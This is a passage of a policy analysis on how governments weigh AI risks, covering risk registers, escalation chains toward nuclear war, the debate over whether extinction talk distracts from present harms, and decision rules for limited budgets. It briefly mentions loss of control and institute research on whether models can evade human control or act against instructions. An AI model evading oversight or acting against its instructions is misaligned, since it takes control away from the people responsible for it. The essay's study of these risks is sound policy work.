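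Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is the clearest candidate for its own scenario in the register. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include it. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept a separate AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios and covered "the full spectrum" of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society.

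The government assesses loss of control, but in a separate register from pandemics and floods. Jarvis did not say how likely the department thought loss of control was or how it compared with other dangers. The main strength of the national register was that it used one scale. If the two registers use different scales, a minister with one budget for both cannot easily tell which risk deserves more money.

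Part of the difficulty is defining the risk. Another MP asked the science department how it defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. The department's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in March that many experts took the possibility seriously. He described research on it but gave no definition. If an AI agent broke out of its test environment and engineers shut it down an hour later, one department could record a loss of control and another a cyber incident, or each could assume that the other had recorded it.

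The probability of loss of control is just as hard to agree on. The House of Lords Library says experts have identified theoretical pathways to it, but its likelihood and impact are uncertain. Officials could still plot it on the national risk register's grid with wide error bars, which the register already uses to show uncertainty. Bars stretching from under 0.2% to 25% would reflect the uncertainty but would be little help in setting priorities.

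The AI Security Institute has a narrower list of risks than the department. Narayan told Parliament that the institute focuses on cyber misuse, chemical or biological risks, and autonomous AI capabilities. It studies whether models are developing abilities that would help them evade human control, and whether they tend to act against their instructions. It also runs the Alignment Project, a funding consortium that will give researchers up to £27 million to work on keeping AI systems aligned with people's goals.

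These priorities most resemble a ranking by accessibility, with loss of control added. They also reflect what an institute can test. Researchers can give a model a simulated network or a set of chemistry questions and measure how well it does, as in the cyber tests that Astra passed. No similar test would show whether a new sensor had made a rival's submarines easier to find. The institute's list therefore does not necessarily mean that officials consider nuclear stability less important.

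Testing can give warnings that a register cannot. In June a government minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The owner of a cyberattack scenario could use pre-release test results to revise the scenario's likelihood before criminals had similar tools. The register was published in July and the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, so the next update should help show whether owners do this.

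### Priorities in Europe, China, the United States and Australia

The European Union has a list for companies. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess if they sign:

- help with CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour

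The code does not rank the four risks. It comes closest to ranking them by accessibility, since its descriptions of CBRN attacks and cyberattacks both include lowering the barriers for malicious actors. Developers must also look for other systemic risks. But they can only assess what their own models might do, and have no way to judge how a nuclear power would react to losing track of its rival's missiles.

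China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers much more. A national standards committee published the second version in September 2025. It separates risks that come from the technology itself, risks from how people use it, and wider effects on society. The risks it lists include cyberattacks, the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and AI escaping human control. The committee suggests grading risks by where and how widely people use a system and how capable it is. This resembles a combined method more than it resembles any of the three rankings. Such a broad catalogue helps regulators avoid overlooking risks, but is less useful for deciding which ones to leave aside.

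The United States has set its priorities mainly through testing. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, added radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. An accessibility ranking would cover the same subjects, but focusing on "demonstrable" risks also requires evidence, which is what makes ranking by present harm attractive. This requirement favours dangers that testers can reproduce in a laboratory over those that would appear only in a crisis between states.

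Australia had no public national risk assessment in 2025, so outsiders could not see how its government ranked AI against other dangers. Good Ancestors' expert survey partly filled the gap, but it recorded specialists' opinions and did not bind any department. In November 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. Such an institute can tell ministers what a model can do, but they would still need a common scale to compare that danger with a bushfire or a pandemic, and voters could not check the comparison unless that scale was published.

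The nuclear entries in these lists mostly concern AI helping somebody to build or use a nuclear weapon. Governments deal with AI's effect on deterrence elsewhere, through defence ministries and diplomacy. Examples include the promises of human control by the United States, China, Britain and France, and the American defence law that calls for a human in the loop. In Britain's public register, the official response to nuclear miscalculation includes work within the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mainly aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty does not cover what software a nuclear-armed state may use to detect an attack.

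This division of labour is partly sensible, because an AI testing institute has few people who understand submarines and no authority to negotiate with Russia. It becomes a problem if the defence ministry relies on the institute to monitor the technology and the institute relies on the ministry to monitor its military effects. Classified assessments may already connect the technology to those effects, but in the public documents no department is responsible for estimating how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war.

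## Whether the risks feed one another and compete for attention

Britain's risk register scores cyberattacks, terrorism and nuclear miscalculation separately, but one of them could cause another. If hacking a military network could start a war, preventing hacks would also help prevent wars, and it would matter less which a government put first. The order matters more if the risks compete for the same officials, so that assigning one to nuclear crises leaves one fewer to work on fraud.

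The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) traces many of these links. It draws on workshops with more than 300 participants and received some of its funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence and argues that AI can raise all three at once. The formula is only a rough guide because the factors affect one another. For example, attackers adapt to new defences. The report also acknowledges a "thin empirical base", so each step in a chain of events needs checking.

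### Fast targeting in a war between nuclear powers

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and one uses AI to find and strike targets. There is good evidence that AI can speed up targeting. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day with the help of the Maven software.

Some of the targets would also have to be part of the opponent's nuclear forces or support them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a state may see a conventional strike on its sensors or command posts as an attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar that detects nuclear missiles, and in June 2025 they hit Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

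Speed then gives the country under attack less time to work out what the attacker intends. At 1,000 strikes a day, a government that needed six hours to find out why the enemy had hit a radar would suffer 250 more strikes in that time. Garcia argues in *AI in military decision-making* that leaders might feel compelled to authorise a response before they fully understood the situation. This is plausible, but the war in Iran did not test it, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

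The final step, from a misread strike to the use of nuclear weapons, is conjecture. Russia did not use them after either Ukrainian attack, but this is only weak evidence of safety because the attacks left most of its nuclear forces intact. Targeting software could even help prevent this escalation if commanders had it flag every site connected to nuclear forces and required a political leader to approve any strike on those sites.

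### A break-in that looks like the start of an attack

A cyber intrusion could start a war if the victim mistook spying for preparation for a nuclear strike. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has documented a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but there is no public evidence of AI agents inside a nuclear command network.

Victims can easily misjudge an intruder, because the access that lets someone copy files may later let them cut a communications link. In February 1998, for example, hackers broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq, but before anyone retaliated, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and another in Israel.

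There is also a precedent for answering hackers with force. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, though the two sides were already exchanging fire. Governments have usually been more restrained. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, malicious software that spread far beyond its target and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Western governments responded with sanctions and criminal charges.

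No intrusion has led to nuclear use, but a Soviet false alarm in 1983 suggests how one could make a crisis worse. Satellites signalled incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning false. That judgement would have been harder if he had known of an intruder in the warning network, because the intruder might have forged the alarm, or the intrusion might have been the first move in a real attack.

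### A small terrorist attack that leads to something worse

Terrorists can learn from a small attack before they attempt a larger one. In June 1994 Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, nine months before its attack on the Tokyo subway. The case supports Hersman and Nelson's argument that smaller attacks can serve as warnings, but investigators can misread them, as police did in Matsumoto when they at first suspected a local resident. Groups now asking chatbots about explosives may learn enough to build chemical or biological weapons, but this is conjecture, since the hardest steps in building those weapons are different.

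A government may also go to war over a terrorist attack, and the evidence for this is strong even between nuclear powers. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and struck sites there on 7 May. The two countries exchanged missile and drone attacks for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. The death toll alone does not explain the response, because India did not strike Pakistan after the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, which killed 166 people.

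This chain lacks evidence about AI. Attackers can provoke a crisis with rifles, so AI adds to the danger only if it makes such attacks more frequent or more likely to succeed. The last step, from a limited war to a nuclear one, has not happened.

### Which present harms lead upward

To illustrate how these chains affect priorities with invented figures, suppose that ten serious intrusions a year reach networks connected to nuclear forces, victims mistake one in 1,000 for the start of an attack, and one mistake in 100 ends in nuclear war. The yearly chance of war by this route would be about 10 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Halving any of the three figures would halve that chance. Halving the number of intrusions would therefore do as much to prevent war as halving the share that governments mistake for attacks, and it would also reduce the theft and disruption that intrusions cause even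 without a war.

The later links may deserve priority because several chains share them. If the three chains contributed equally to the risk of nuclear war, halving the number of intrusions, which affect only one chain, would cut the total risk by a sixth. Halving the chance that a leader mistakes an ambiguous event for the start of a nuclear attack would halve that risk if every chain included that mistake.

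The chains therefore justify starting with only some present harms. An intrusion into a military communications network could plausibly lead to war, while the theft of card numbers from an online shop almost certainly could not. A government may have other good reasons to act against the theft, such as the number of victims.

Strategic dangers can cause present harms. Garcia argues that competition between states may push them to adopt military AI before testing it enough. The Federation of American Scientists warns that leaders who fear a rival will gain a permanent lead may weaken safety constraints. If so, easing that competition could prevent some of the targeting errors that already kill civilians, which is a reason to start with the strategic danger.

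### Sudden catastrophe or gradual erosion

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a broader case for taking present harms seriously. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or cause a decline from which it never recovers. Under what Kasirzadeh calls the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt and usually caused by a superintelligent AI. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

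The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Years of deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who distrust official information don't cooperate. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without the earlier damage might have recovered from the same attack.

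Damage accumulates only if it happens faster than society repairs it. Suppose a country starts with 100 units of resilience, loses six a year to disruptions and rebuilds four. After 25 years it has 50 left, and a shock of 60 units, which it could once have survived, would overwhelm it. If it rebuilds six a year instead, its resilience stays at 100. The scenario assumes that repair falls behind, but because it is a thought experiment, it cannot show that this will happen.

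One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But most governments and supply chains kept working or recovered, so the pandemic also showed that societies can absorb a very large shock. An unrecoverable collapse is therefore the most speculative part of the argument.

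Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, but does not establish where the critical thresholds lie. Until researchers can locate them, almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse, so the hypothesis does little to help officials choose between harms.

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks is useful for deciding how to organise the work. Kasirzadeh proposes central controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation for decisive risks, and a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data for accumulative ones, much as financial regulators track dangers to the whole banking system. Britain could use such a network to estimate AI's combined effect across the risks on its register.

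*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) defends the more modest claim that present AI harms can worsen other existential risks. This is easier to accept. If false information made the public distrust health officials, for instance, an engineered pandemic could kill more people even if society never came close to collapse.

### The claim that catastrophe is a distraction

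Even if two risks are linked, work on one may take attention away from the other. This concern became prominent in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An essay in Noema warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, researchers and the public from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

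*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords took a similar view. The Lords thought fears for humanity's survival were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and terrorist content, but did not rule out a catastrophe.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends on several steps that its supporters do not always separate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version, in which such talk increases hype and investment, and these draw attention from present harms. It suggests that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the worry, which would be a simpler explanation for the timing. Even if the talk attracted investment, people could still work on present harms. The paper does accept that technology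 executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

### What the survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats, another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

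Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

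In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such effect, so reading about existential threats seems unlikely to consistently distract people from immediate harms. Its participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

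These are good experiments on individual concern, but reading five headlines is different from following years of news coverage. They also provide little evidence about ministries, because a person can worry more about two dangers without giving anything up. A ministry with 20 AI specialists that moves five of them to catastrophic risks has 15 left for everything else. But if fear of catastrophe persuades the treasury to fund ten new posts, the ministry doesn't have to move anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas and allocate funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

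### Laws, remits and budgets

American policy documents provide some evidence about official agendas. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used a language model's classifications of 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
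|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |

Nearly five times as many documents mention privacy as mention AI pursuing its own goals, the danger at the centre of most talk of extinction. None of the state committee reports in *Regulating AI* (2026) addressed AI pursuing its own goals, while 27% discussed overreliance on AI. Neither set of documents shows that talk of extinction has taken over lawmakers' agendas.

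The comparison changes if dangerous capabilities also count as a catastrophic risk, since more federal documents mention them than mention discrimination. The counts also give a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. Most importantly, a document can mention ten risks as easily as one, so mentions are not limited in the way staff and money are. To test whether one risk distracts from another, researchers would need to track spending on each over time and compare it with what would otherwise have been spent.

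Britain provides a clearer case of an institution dropping a subject. When Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, its remit included both "social harms like bias and misinformation" and the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department, nevertheless called the change a "reset" in its official announcement.

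When the institute dropped bias, it was partly choosing between present harms, not turning to concentrate on extinction. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's concerns, and people already use AI for the last three.

Other bodies may have taken up the work on bias. In *AI Security Institute*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Lloyd (2025) said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems, using equality and data protection laws. Whether bias now gets less attention overall depends on how many people those regulators assign to it.

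Work on AI risks may also compete for money with efforts to promote AI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government allocated £2 billion to its plan for expanding the use of AI, and that £240 million of this, or 12%, would go to the institute. The plan also pays for a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research and up to £500 million for a unit to develop British AI. A minister who wanted more work on bias could therefore take the money from promoting AI without cutting the work on bioweapons.

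Governments can hire more specialists, but they cannot give ministers more time. If one risk does distract from another, it is therefore most likely to happen at the top of government. The long wait for a cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda in 2001 may be an example, though the Bush administration's focus on states did not necessarily cause the delay.

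## Choosing where to act with limited staff, money and influence

A minister who can fund only one new programme needs a rule for choosing it. Black and colleagues divide the available methods into two families. One family, risk-based methods, is used to find the plan that does best against a few likely scenarios. Using these methods requires confidence in estimates of both probability and impact.

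When analysts lack that confidence, officials can use uncertainty-based methods to look for a plan that minimises regret across many plausible scenarios. *Regret* is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result that was possible in the same circumstances. In robust decision making, for example, analysts test a plan in many simulated futures to find the conditions in which it fails. In assumptions-based planning, they list the beliefs a plan depends on and watch for signs that one of them is wrong.

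### One choice under three rules

Let *v(a, s)* be the number of lives that programme *a* saves in situation *s*, and let *p(s)* be the probability of that situation. Officials could then choose between programmes in several ways:

- Under *expected value*, they multiply *v(a, s)* by *p(s)* for each situation, add up the results, and choose the programme with the highest total.
- Under *maximin*, they look at the fewest lives each programme might save and choose the programme for which this number is highest.
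- Under *minimax regret*, they take the most lives that any programme could save in each situation and subtract *v(a, s)*. They then choose the programme whose largest regret is smallest.

Only expected value requires probabilities.

Suppose a mid-sized state can fund nuclear diplomacy, cyber defence or counter-terrorism. The figures in this example are invented. The state's experts cannot agree whether the nuclear risk is low, in which case nuclear diplomacy would save 1 expected life, or high, in which case it would save 100. They also disagree about terrorism, so their estimates for counter-terrorism are either 5 or 50. They know enough about cyberattacks to expect cyber defence to save 36 lives in every situation.

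| Programme | Both risks low | Only terrorism high | Only nuclear high | Both risks high | Fewest lives saved | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear work | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 49 |
| Cyber defence | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 64 |
| Counter-terrorism | 5 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 95 |

Under the maximin rule, the state chooses the programme with the best worst case. That is cyber defence, which saves at least 36 lives, while nuclear work might save only 1 and counter-terrorism only 5. Under minimax regret, the state chooses the programme whose largest possible shortfall from the best result is smallest. That is nuclear work, which at worst saves 1 life when counter-terrorism would have saved 50, a shortfall of 49. If the nuclear risk is high, cyber defence would save 64 fewer lives than nuclear work, and counter-terrorism could save 95 fewer.

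For expected value, let *q* be the chance that the nuclear risk is high. Nuclear work then saves an average of

*1 × (1 − q) + 100 × q = 1 + 99q*

lives. This is more than 36 when *q* is above 35/99, or about 35%. By the same method, counter-terrorism beats cyber defence only if the terrorist risk is at least 69% likely to be high.

Maximin can be far too cautious. If cyber defence saved only 2 lives, a government following the rule would still choose it over nuclear work, giving up a chance to save 100 people to save one more life in the worst case.

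Minimax regret rewards experts for exaggerating. If their high figure for nuclear work were 80 lives instead of 100, the largest regret from cyber defence would fall to 44, and a government using the rule would choose cyber defence. So an expert who wanted money for nuclear work would have a reason to say 100.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that isn't chosen can also change which option is. For example, a fourth programme might save 110 lives if the nuclear risk is low and none if it is high. Adding it would raise the largest regret to 109 for nuclear work and 74 for cyber defence, while its own would be 100. Cyber defence would now be chosen, although neither it nor nuclear work had changed.

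Expected value avoids maximin's excessive caution, and adding a losing option cannot change which option it ranks first. Advocates can still gain by exaggerating, since raising the high figure for nuclear work from 80 lives to 100 lowers the threshold from about 44% to 35%. The method also needs a probability that the experts cannot agree on, though it may not need an exact one. If one expert puts *q* at 5% and another at 20%, both estimates are below 35%, so both experts should prefer cyber defence to nuclear work. Officials can avoid a lot of argument by working out the threshold before they ask anyone for a probability.

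If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, research may be more valuable than either programme. At *q* = 35%, nuclear work and cyber defence each save about 36 lives on average. If the state could first learn from a study whether the nuclear risk was high, the average would rise to 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 36, or about 58. No real study could settle the question completely, but the possible gain helps explain why Black and colleagues want governments to keep revising their priorities as they learn.

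### The same risk for states of different sizes

The number of lives saved in the example depends on the size of each risk and on how much of it the state can remove. Suppose the nuclear risk is 100 expected deaths on the low estimate and 10,000 on the high one, and the mid-sized state can remove 1% of it. Cyberattacks would cause 120 deaths, and the state can prevent 30% of them. Nuclear work would then save 1 life on the low estimate or 100 on the high one, while cyber work would save 36. On the high estimate, the nuclear risk is 83 times as large as the cyber risk, but nuclear work saves less than three times as many lives.

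The choice changes if the state has more or less influence over nuclear weapons:

| State | Share of nuclear risk it can remove | Lives saved if the risk is low or high | Nuclear work beats cyber defence if the chance of high risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | 0.3% | 0.3 or 30 | Never |
| Middle power | 1% | 1 or 100 | 35% |
| Superpower | 5% | 5 or 500 | 6% |

The small state should choose cyber defence even if it is certain the nuclear risk is high. The table uses the same figure of 36 lives saved by cyber defence for every country, but a superpower has more people and computers to protect, so its real threshold would be higher than 6%.

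A government could therefore agree with its allies about how dangerous each risk is and still be right to work on a different risk. The Delphi study's estimates of how far mitigation could reduce each risk cannot show such differences, because they are not specific to any country.

### What each kind of state can do

The levers that depend most on a country's size are those that require influence over others:

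| Lever | Superpower | Middle power | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Limit its own nuclear forces in return for limits on a rival's | Host talks, build coalitions and urge restraint | Mediate, or contribute specialist knowledge |
| Export and procurement rules | Restrict sales of advanced chips and models | Set terms for access to its market, ideally with other countries | Set conditions on what it buys |
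| Model testing | Test its own companies' models before release | Run a testing institute, but negotiate for access to foreign models | Test models in local languages and use other countries' results |
| Screening of DNA orders | Regulate a large share of suppliers | Regulate suppliers at home and laboratories that buy abroad | Require laboratories to buy from suppliers that screen |

A superpower has the most leverage over technology companies but may choose not to use it. The United States could demand much more from them than Norway or Barbados could. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

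A middle power such as Australia can take some measures alone, but others depend on foreign governments or companies. In September 2025 The Strategist proposed that Australia urge the United States and China to slow their race towards AGI. This would cost little, but both countries could ignore it. It also proposed widening Australia's critical infrastructure law, which then covered AI facilities only if they served the government or other critical infrastructure. Parliament could do that without anyone else's agreement. Its proposed rules for AI developers would be harder to enforce, because Australia can control what a foreign company sells there but has little say over how the company trains its models.

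Middle powers are also affected by rules that others write. Black and colleagues warn that the United States and China might agree on an approach to AI that does not suit everyone else. Britain has left the EU and can no longer directly influence its AI rules, but British companies that sell there have to follow them.

Small states can have more influence if they specialise. Black and colleagues note that Sweden and other small countries with relevant expertise were influential mediators in Cold War nuclear diplomacy. The Netherlands, which they also count as a small state, is home to ASML, which makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Dutch export rules therefore matter far more than the country's size would suggest.

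Most small states have no such company, but they can still set conditions when they buy AI. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, so that her government could cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. A company might refuse to sell to such a small market, so the demand would be stronger if several countries made it together. The switch could help if a bank's own AI agent malfunctioned, but it would not stop a foreign criminal running an open-weight model.

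Screening DNA orders works better when many countries require it. Before making and shipping DNA, suppliers check the sequence ordered and who the customer is. This could stop an attacker who has a chatbot's instructions but not the material. But if one country requires screening and its neighbour doesn't, the attacker may order from a supplier there.

Patching software protects an organisation whatever other countries do. Governments of any size can also plan for emergencies and require power companies to secure their networks, though small states have fewer specialists to check the work. A government with little foreign influence could therefore sensibly start with these measures.

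### Finding the weakest defences

Before spending money at home, a government needs to know where its defences are weak. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring this with three groups of indicators:

- *Vulnerability* covers conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- *Coping capacity* covers what helps immediately after a shock, such as medical stockpiles. It also includes how widely organisations install software patches.
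- *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as screening DNA orders and training cybersecurity specialists.

The researchers tried the framework on Australia using public data. They concluded that the country might benefit from better medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and stronger cybersecurity practices across government.

The trial could not establish whether Australia was prepared enough, because nobody has defined adequate preparation. Many of the sources were international rankings, so a good score might mean only that other countries did worse. Gandhi and colleagues also found no cybersecurity index with useful detailed data. Officials could use the results as a list of gaps to investigate, but they would still have to estimate how much harm closing each gap would prevent.

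### Lead time and reversibility

Some measures work within weeks, while others take years. Suppose a treaty would save 20 lives a year but take eight years to negotiate, while a patching programme would save 6 lives a year from the start. After ten years, the treaty would have saved 40 lives and the programme 60. The treaty would move ahead after about eleven and a half years, by which time the responsible minister would probably have changed several times. After twenty years, the treaty would have saved 240 lives and the programme 120.

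Governments have reason to start early on risks that take a long time to address, but the early work can be small. Black and colleagues describe how American and Soviet attempts at nuclear dialogue in the 1950s largely failed, and how the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 led to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. A government that keeps a few diplomats working on military AI would be better prepared if a crisis created a similar opportunity.

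Governments can also agree on modest measures first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their forces at sea and on ways to report and learn from incidents. Black and colleagues suggest similar communication channels for military AI, since a full agreement could take decades. A channel might help a government find out whether a strike on a radar was deliberate, though it would not limit anyone's weapons.

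When two risks are otherwise equal, officials should act first on the one whose harm they could not undo. If they are slow to regulate online fraud, they can often compensate the victims later. But once an open-weight model that could help people build biological weapons has been released, they cannot recall the copies.

Some measures can be hard to reverse. A government can easily drop a reporting rule that turns out to be useless. It can also easily repeal restrictions on chip exports, but a rival that has built its own chip factories in response will probably keep those factories. A ministry that dismisses its nuclear specialists may need years to find and train new ones. Officials should therefore demand stronger evidence before taking steps that are hard to reverse.

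### Preparing once for several disasters

Some spending reduces the harm from several risks at once. Britain's national stockpiles and expert response teams, described in the UK government's guide to its risk register, can help in many kinds of disaster.

An office that looks only at AI risks can undervalue emergency planning, which also protects against other dangers. Suppose emergency planning would save 20 lives from cyberattacks, 10 from terrorism and 12 from floods, while cyber defence would save 36, as in the earlier example. An AI office would leave out the floods, count 30 lives for emergency planning and choose cyber defence. A finance ministry that counted all 42 would choose emergency planning. This is a good reason for somebody outside the AI office to make the comparison.

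General preparation has limits, because it mostly reduces the damage after something has gone wrong. It cannot stop a leader from misreading a warning, and no stockpile would be adequate after a nuclear attack on a large city. A stockpiled vaccine may also be useless against an unfamiliar virus. A government that relied only on general preparation would neglect the disasters for which prevention matters most.

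### A minimum for every risk

If different rules rank the risks differently, a government might reasonably refuse to follow any single ranking. It could instead assign at least a few people to each serious risk and the rest to its main priority.

Suppose the state in the three-programme example divides its money equally between nuclear work and cyber defence, and each half-sized programme achieves 70% as much as a full one. The 70% figure could be realistic, because the early work in a programme often does the most good. With this split, the state would save about 26 lives if the nuclear risk were low and 95 if it were high. Its largest regret, measured against the three single programmes, would fall to about 24, half that of nuclear work alone.

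But a half-sized programme might achieve only 30% as much as a full one, for example if a testing team needed ten people to run any useful test and got five. If each half-sized programme achieved that little, the state would save either about 11 lives or about 41. Its largest regret would be 59, higher than if it had put everything into nuclear work. Under minimax regret, dividing the money beats nuclear work alone only if each half-sized programme achieves more than about 38% of what a full one would.

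Doing a minimum of work on every risk takes more staff as the list of risks grows. A ministry with 20 specialists could assign two to each of five risks and have ten left for its priority, but it would not have enough to assign one to each of the Delphi study's 24 risks. Spreading staff across every risk appeals to politicians because nobody's favourite subject is dropped, but each risk may get little attention.

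A small team can still be worthwhile if it has a narrow job, such as tracking a few measurements and warning ministers when they change. It also keeps some expertise in government in case priorities have to change quickly. But it helps only if ministers listen, as the long wait for a cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda in 2001 showed.

For most governments, the best compromise is probably to keep a small minimum set of teams and choose one or two priorities based on what the country can change. A government without enough staff for even these teams will need to share some of the work with others.

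### Sharing the work: the Paris Call and the UN appeal

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to discuss AI safety. The resulting Paris Call, whose text appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits its signers to develop a common framework for testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, create a public repository and share warnings about serious incidents.

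A repository could save a lot of work. If nine countries each had five specialists testing the same three models, 45 people would be doing what one team of five could manage. Some repetition would still be useful, since countries may not want to rely entirely on a foreign institute's results. They would also have to do some of their own testing, because models can be less safe in languages their developers have neglected.

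The Paris Call gives its signatories wide discretion. Developers promise to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the agreement sets no shared risk limits. She reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions. A repository without results from Google's models would have a serious gap.

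Counts of the signers differ. Stanciuc listed six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government's list has nine of each. By 23 November, Macron was citing 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the Call remains open to new signers, which probably explains most of the difference.

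The Call focuses on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, so its priorities are closest to a ranking by accessibility. It does not mention military targeting or nuclear command, so a government that joined would still need other partners to address those problems.

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an international framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged countries to develop it within a year, with independent oversight, while allAfrica quotes him asking them only to "begin discussions" on it. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and help for countries that could not otherwise implement them.

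That help is the main attraction for poorer countries. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. He has proposed a global fund to build their capacity, and participants at the summit suggested regional pools of the chips used to run AI. Neither proposal obliges anyone to pay. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments to meet the one-year target.

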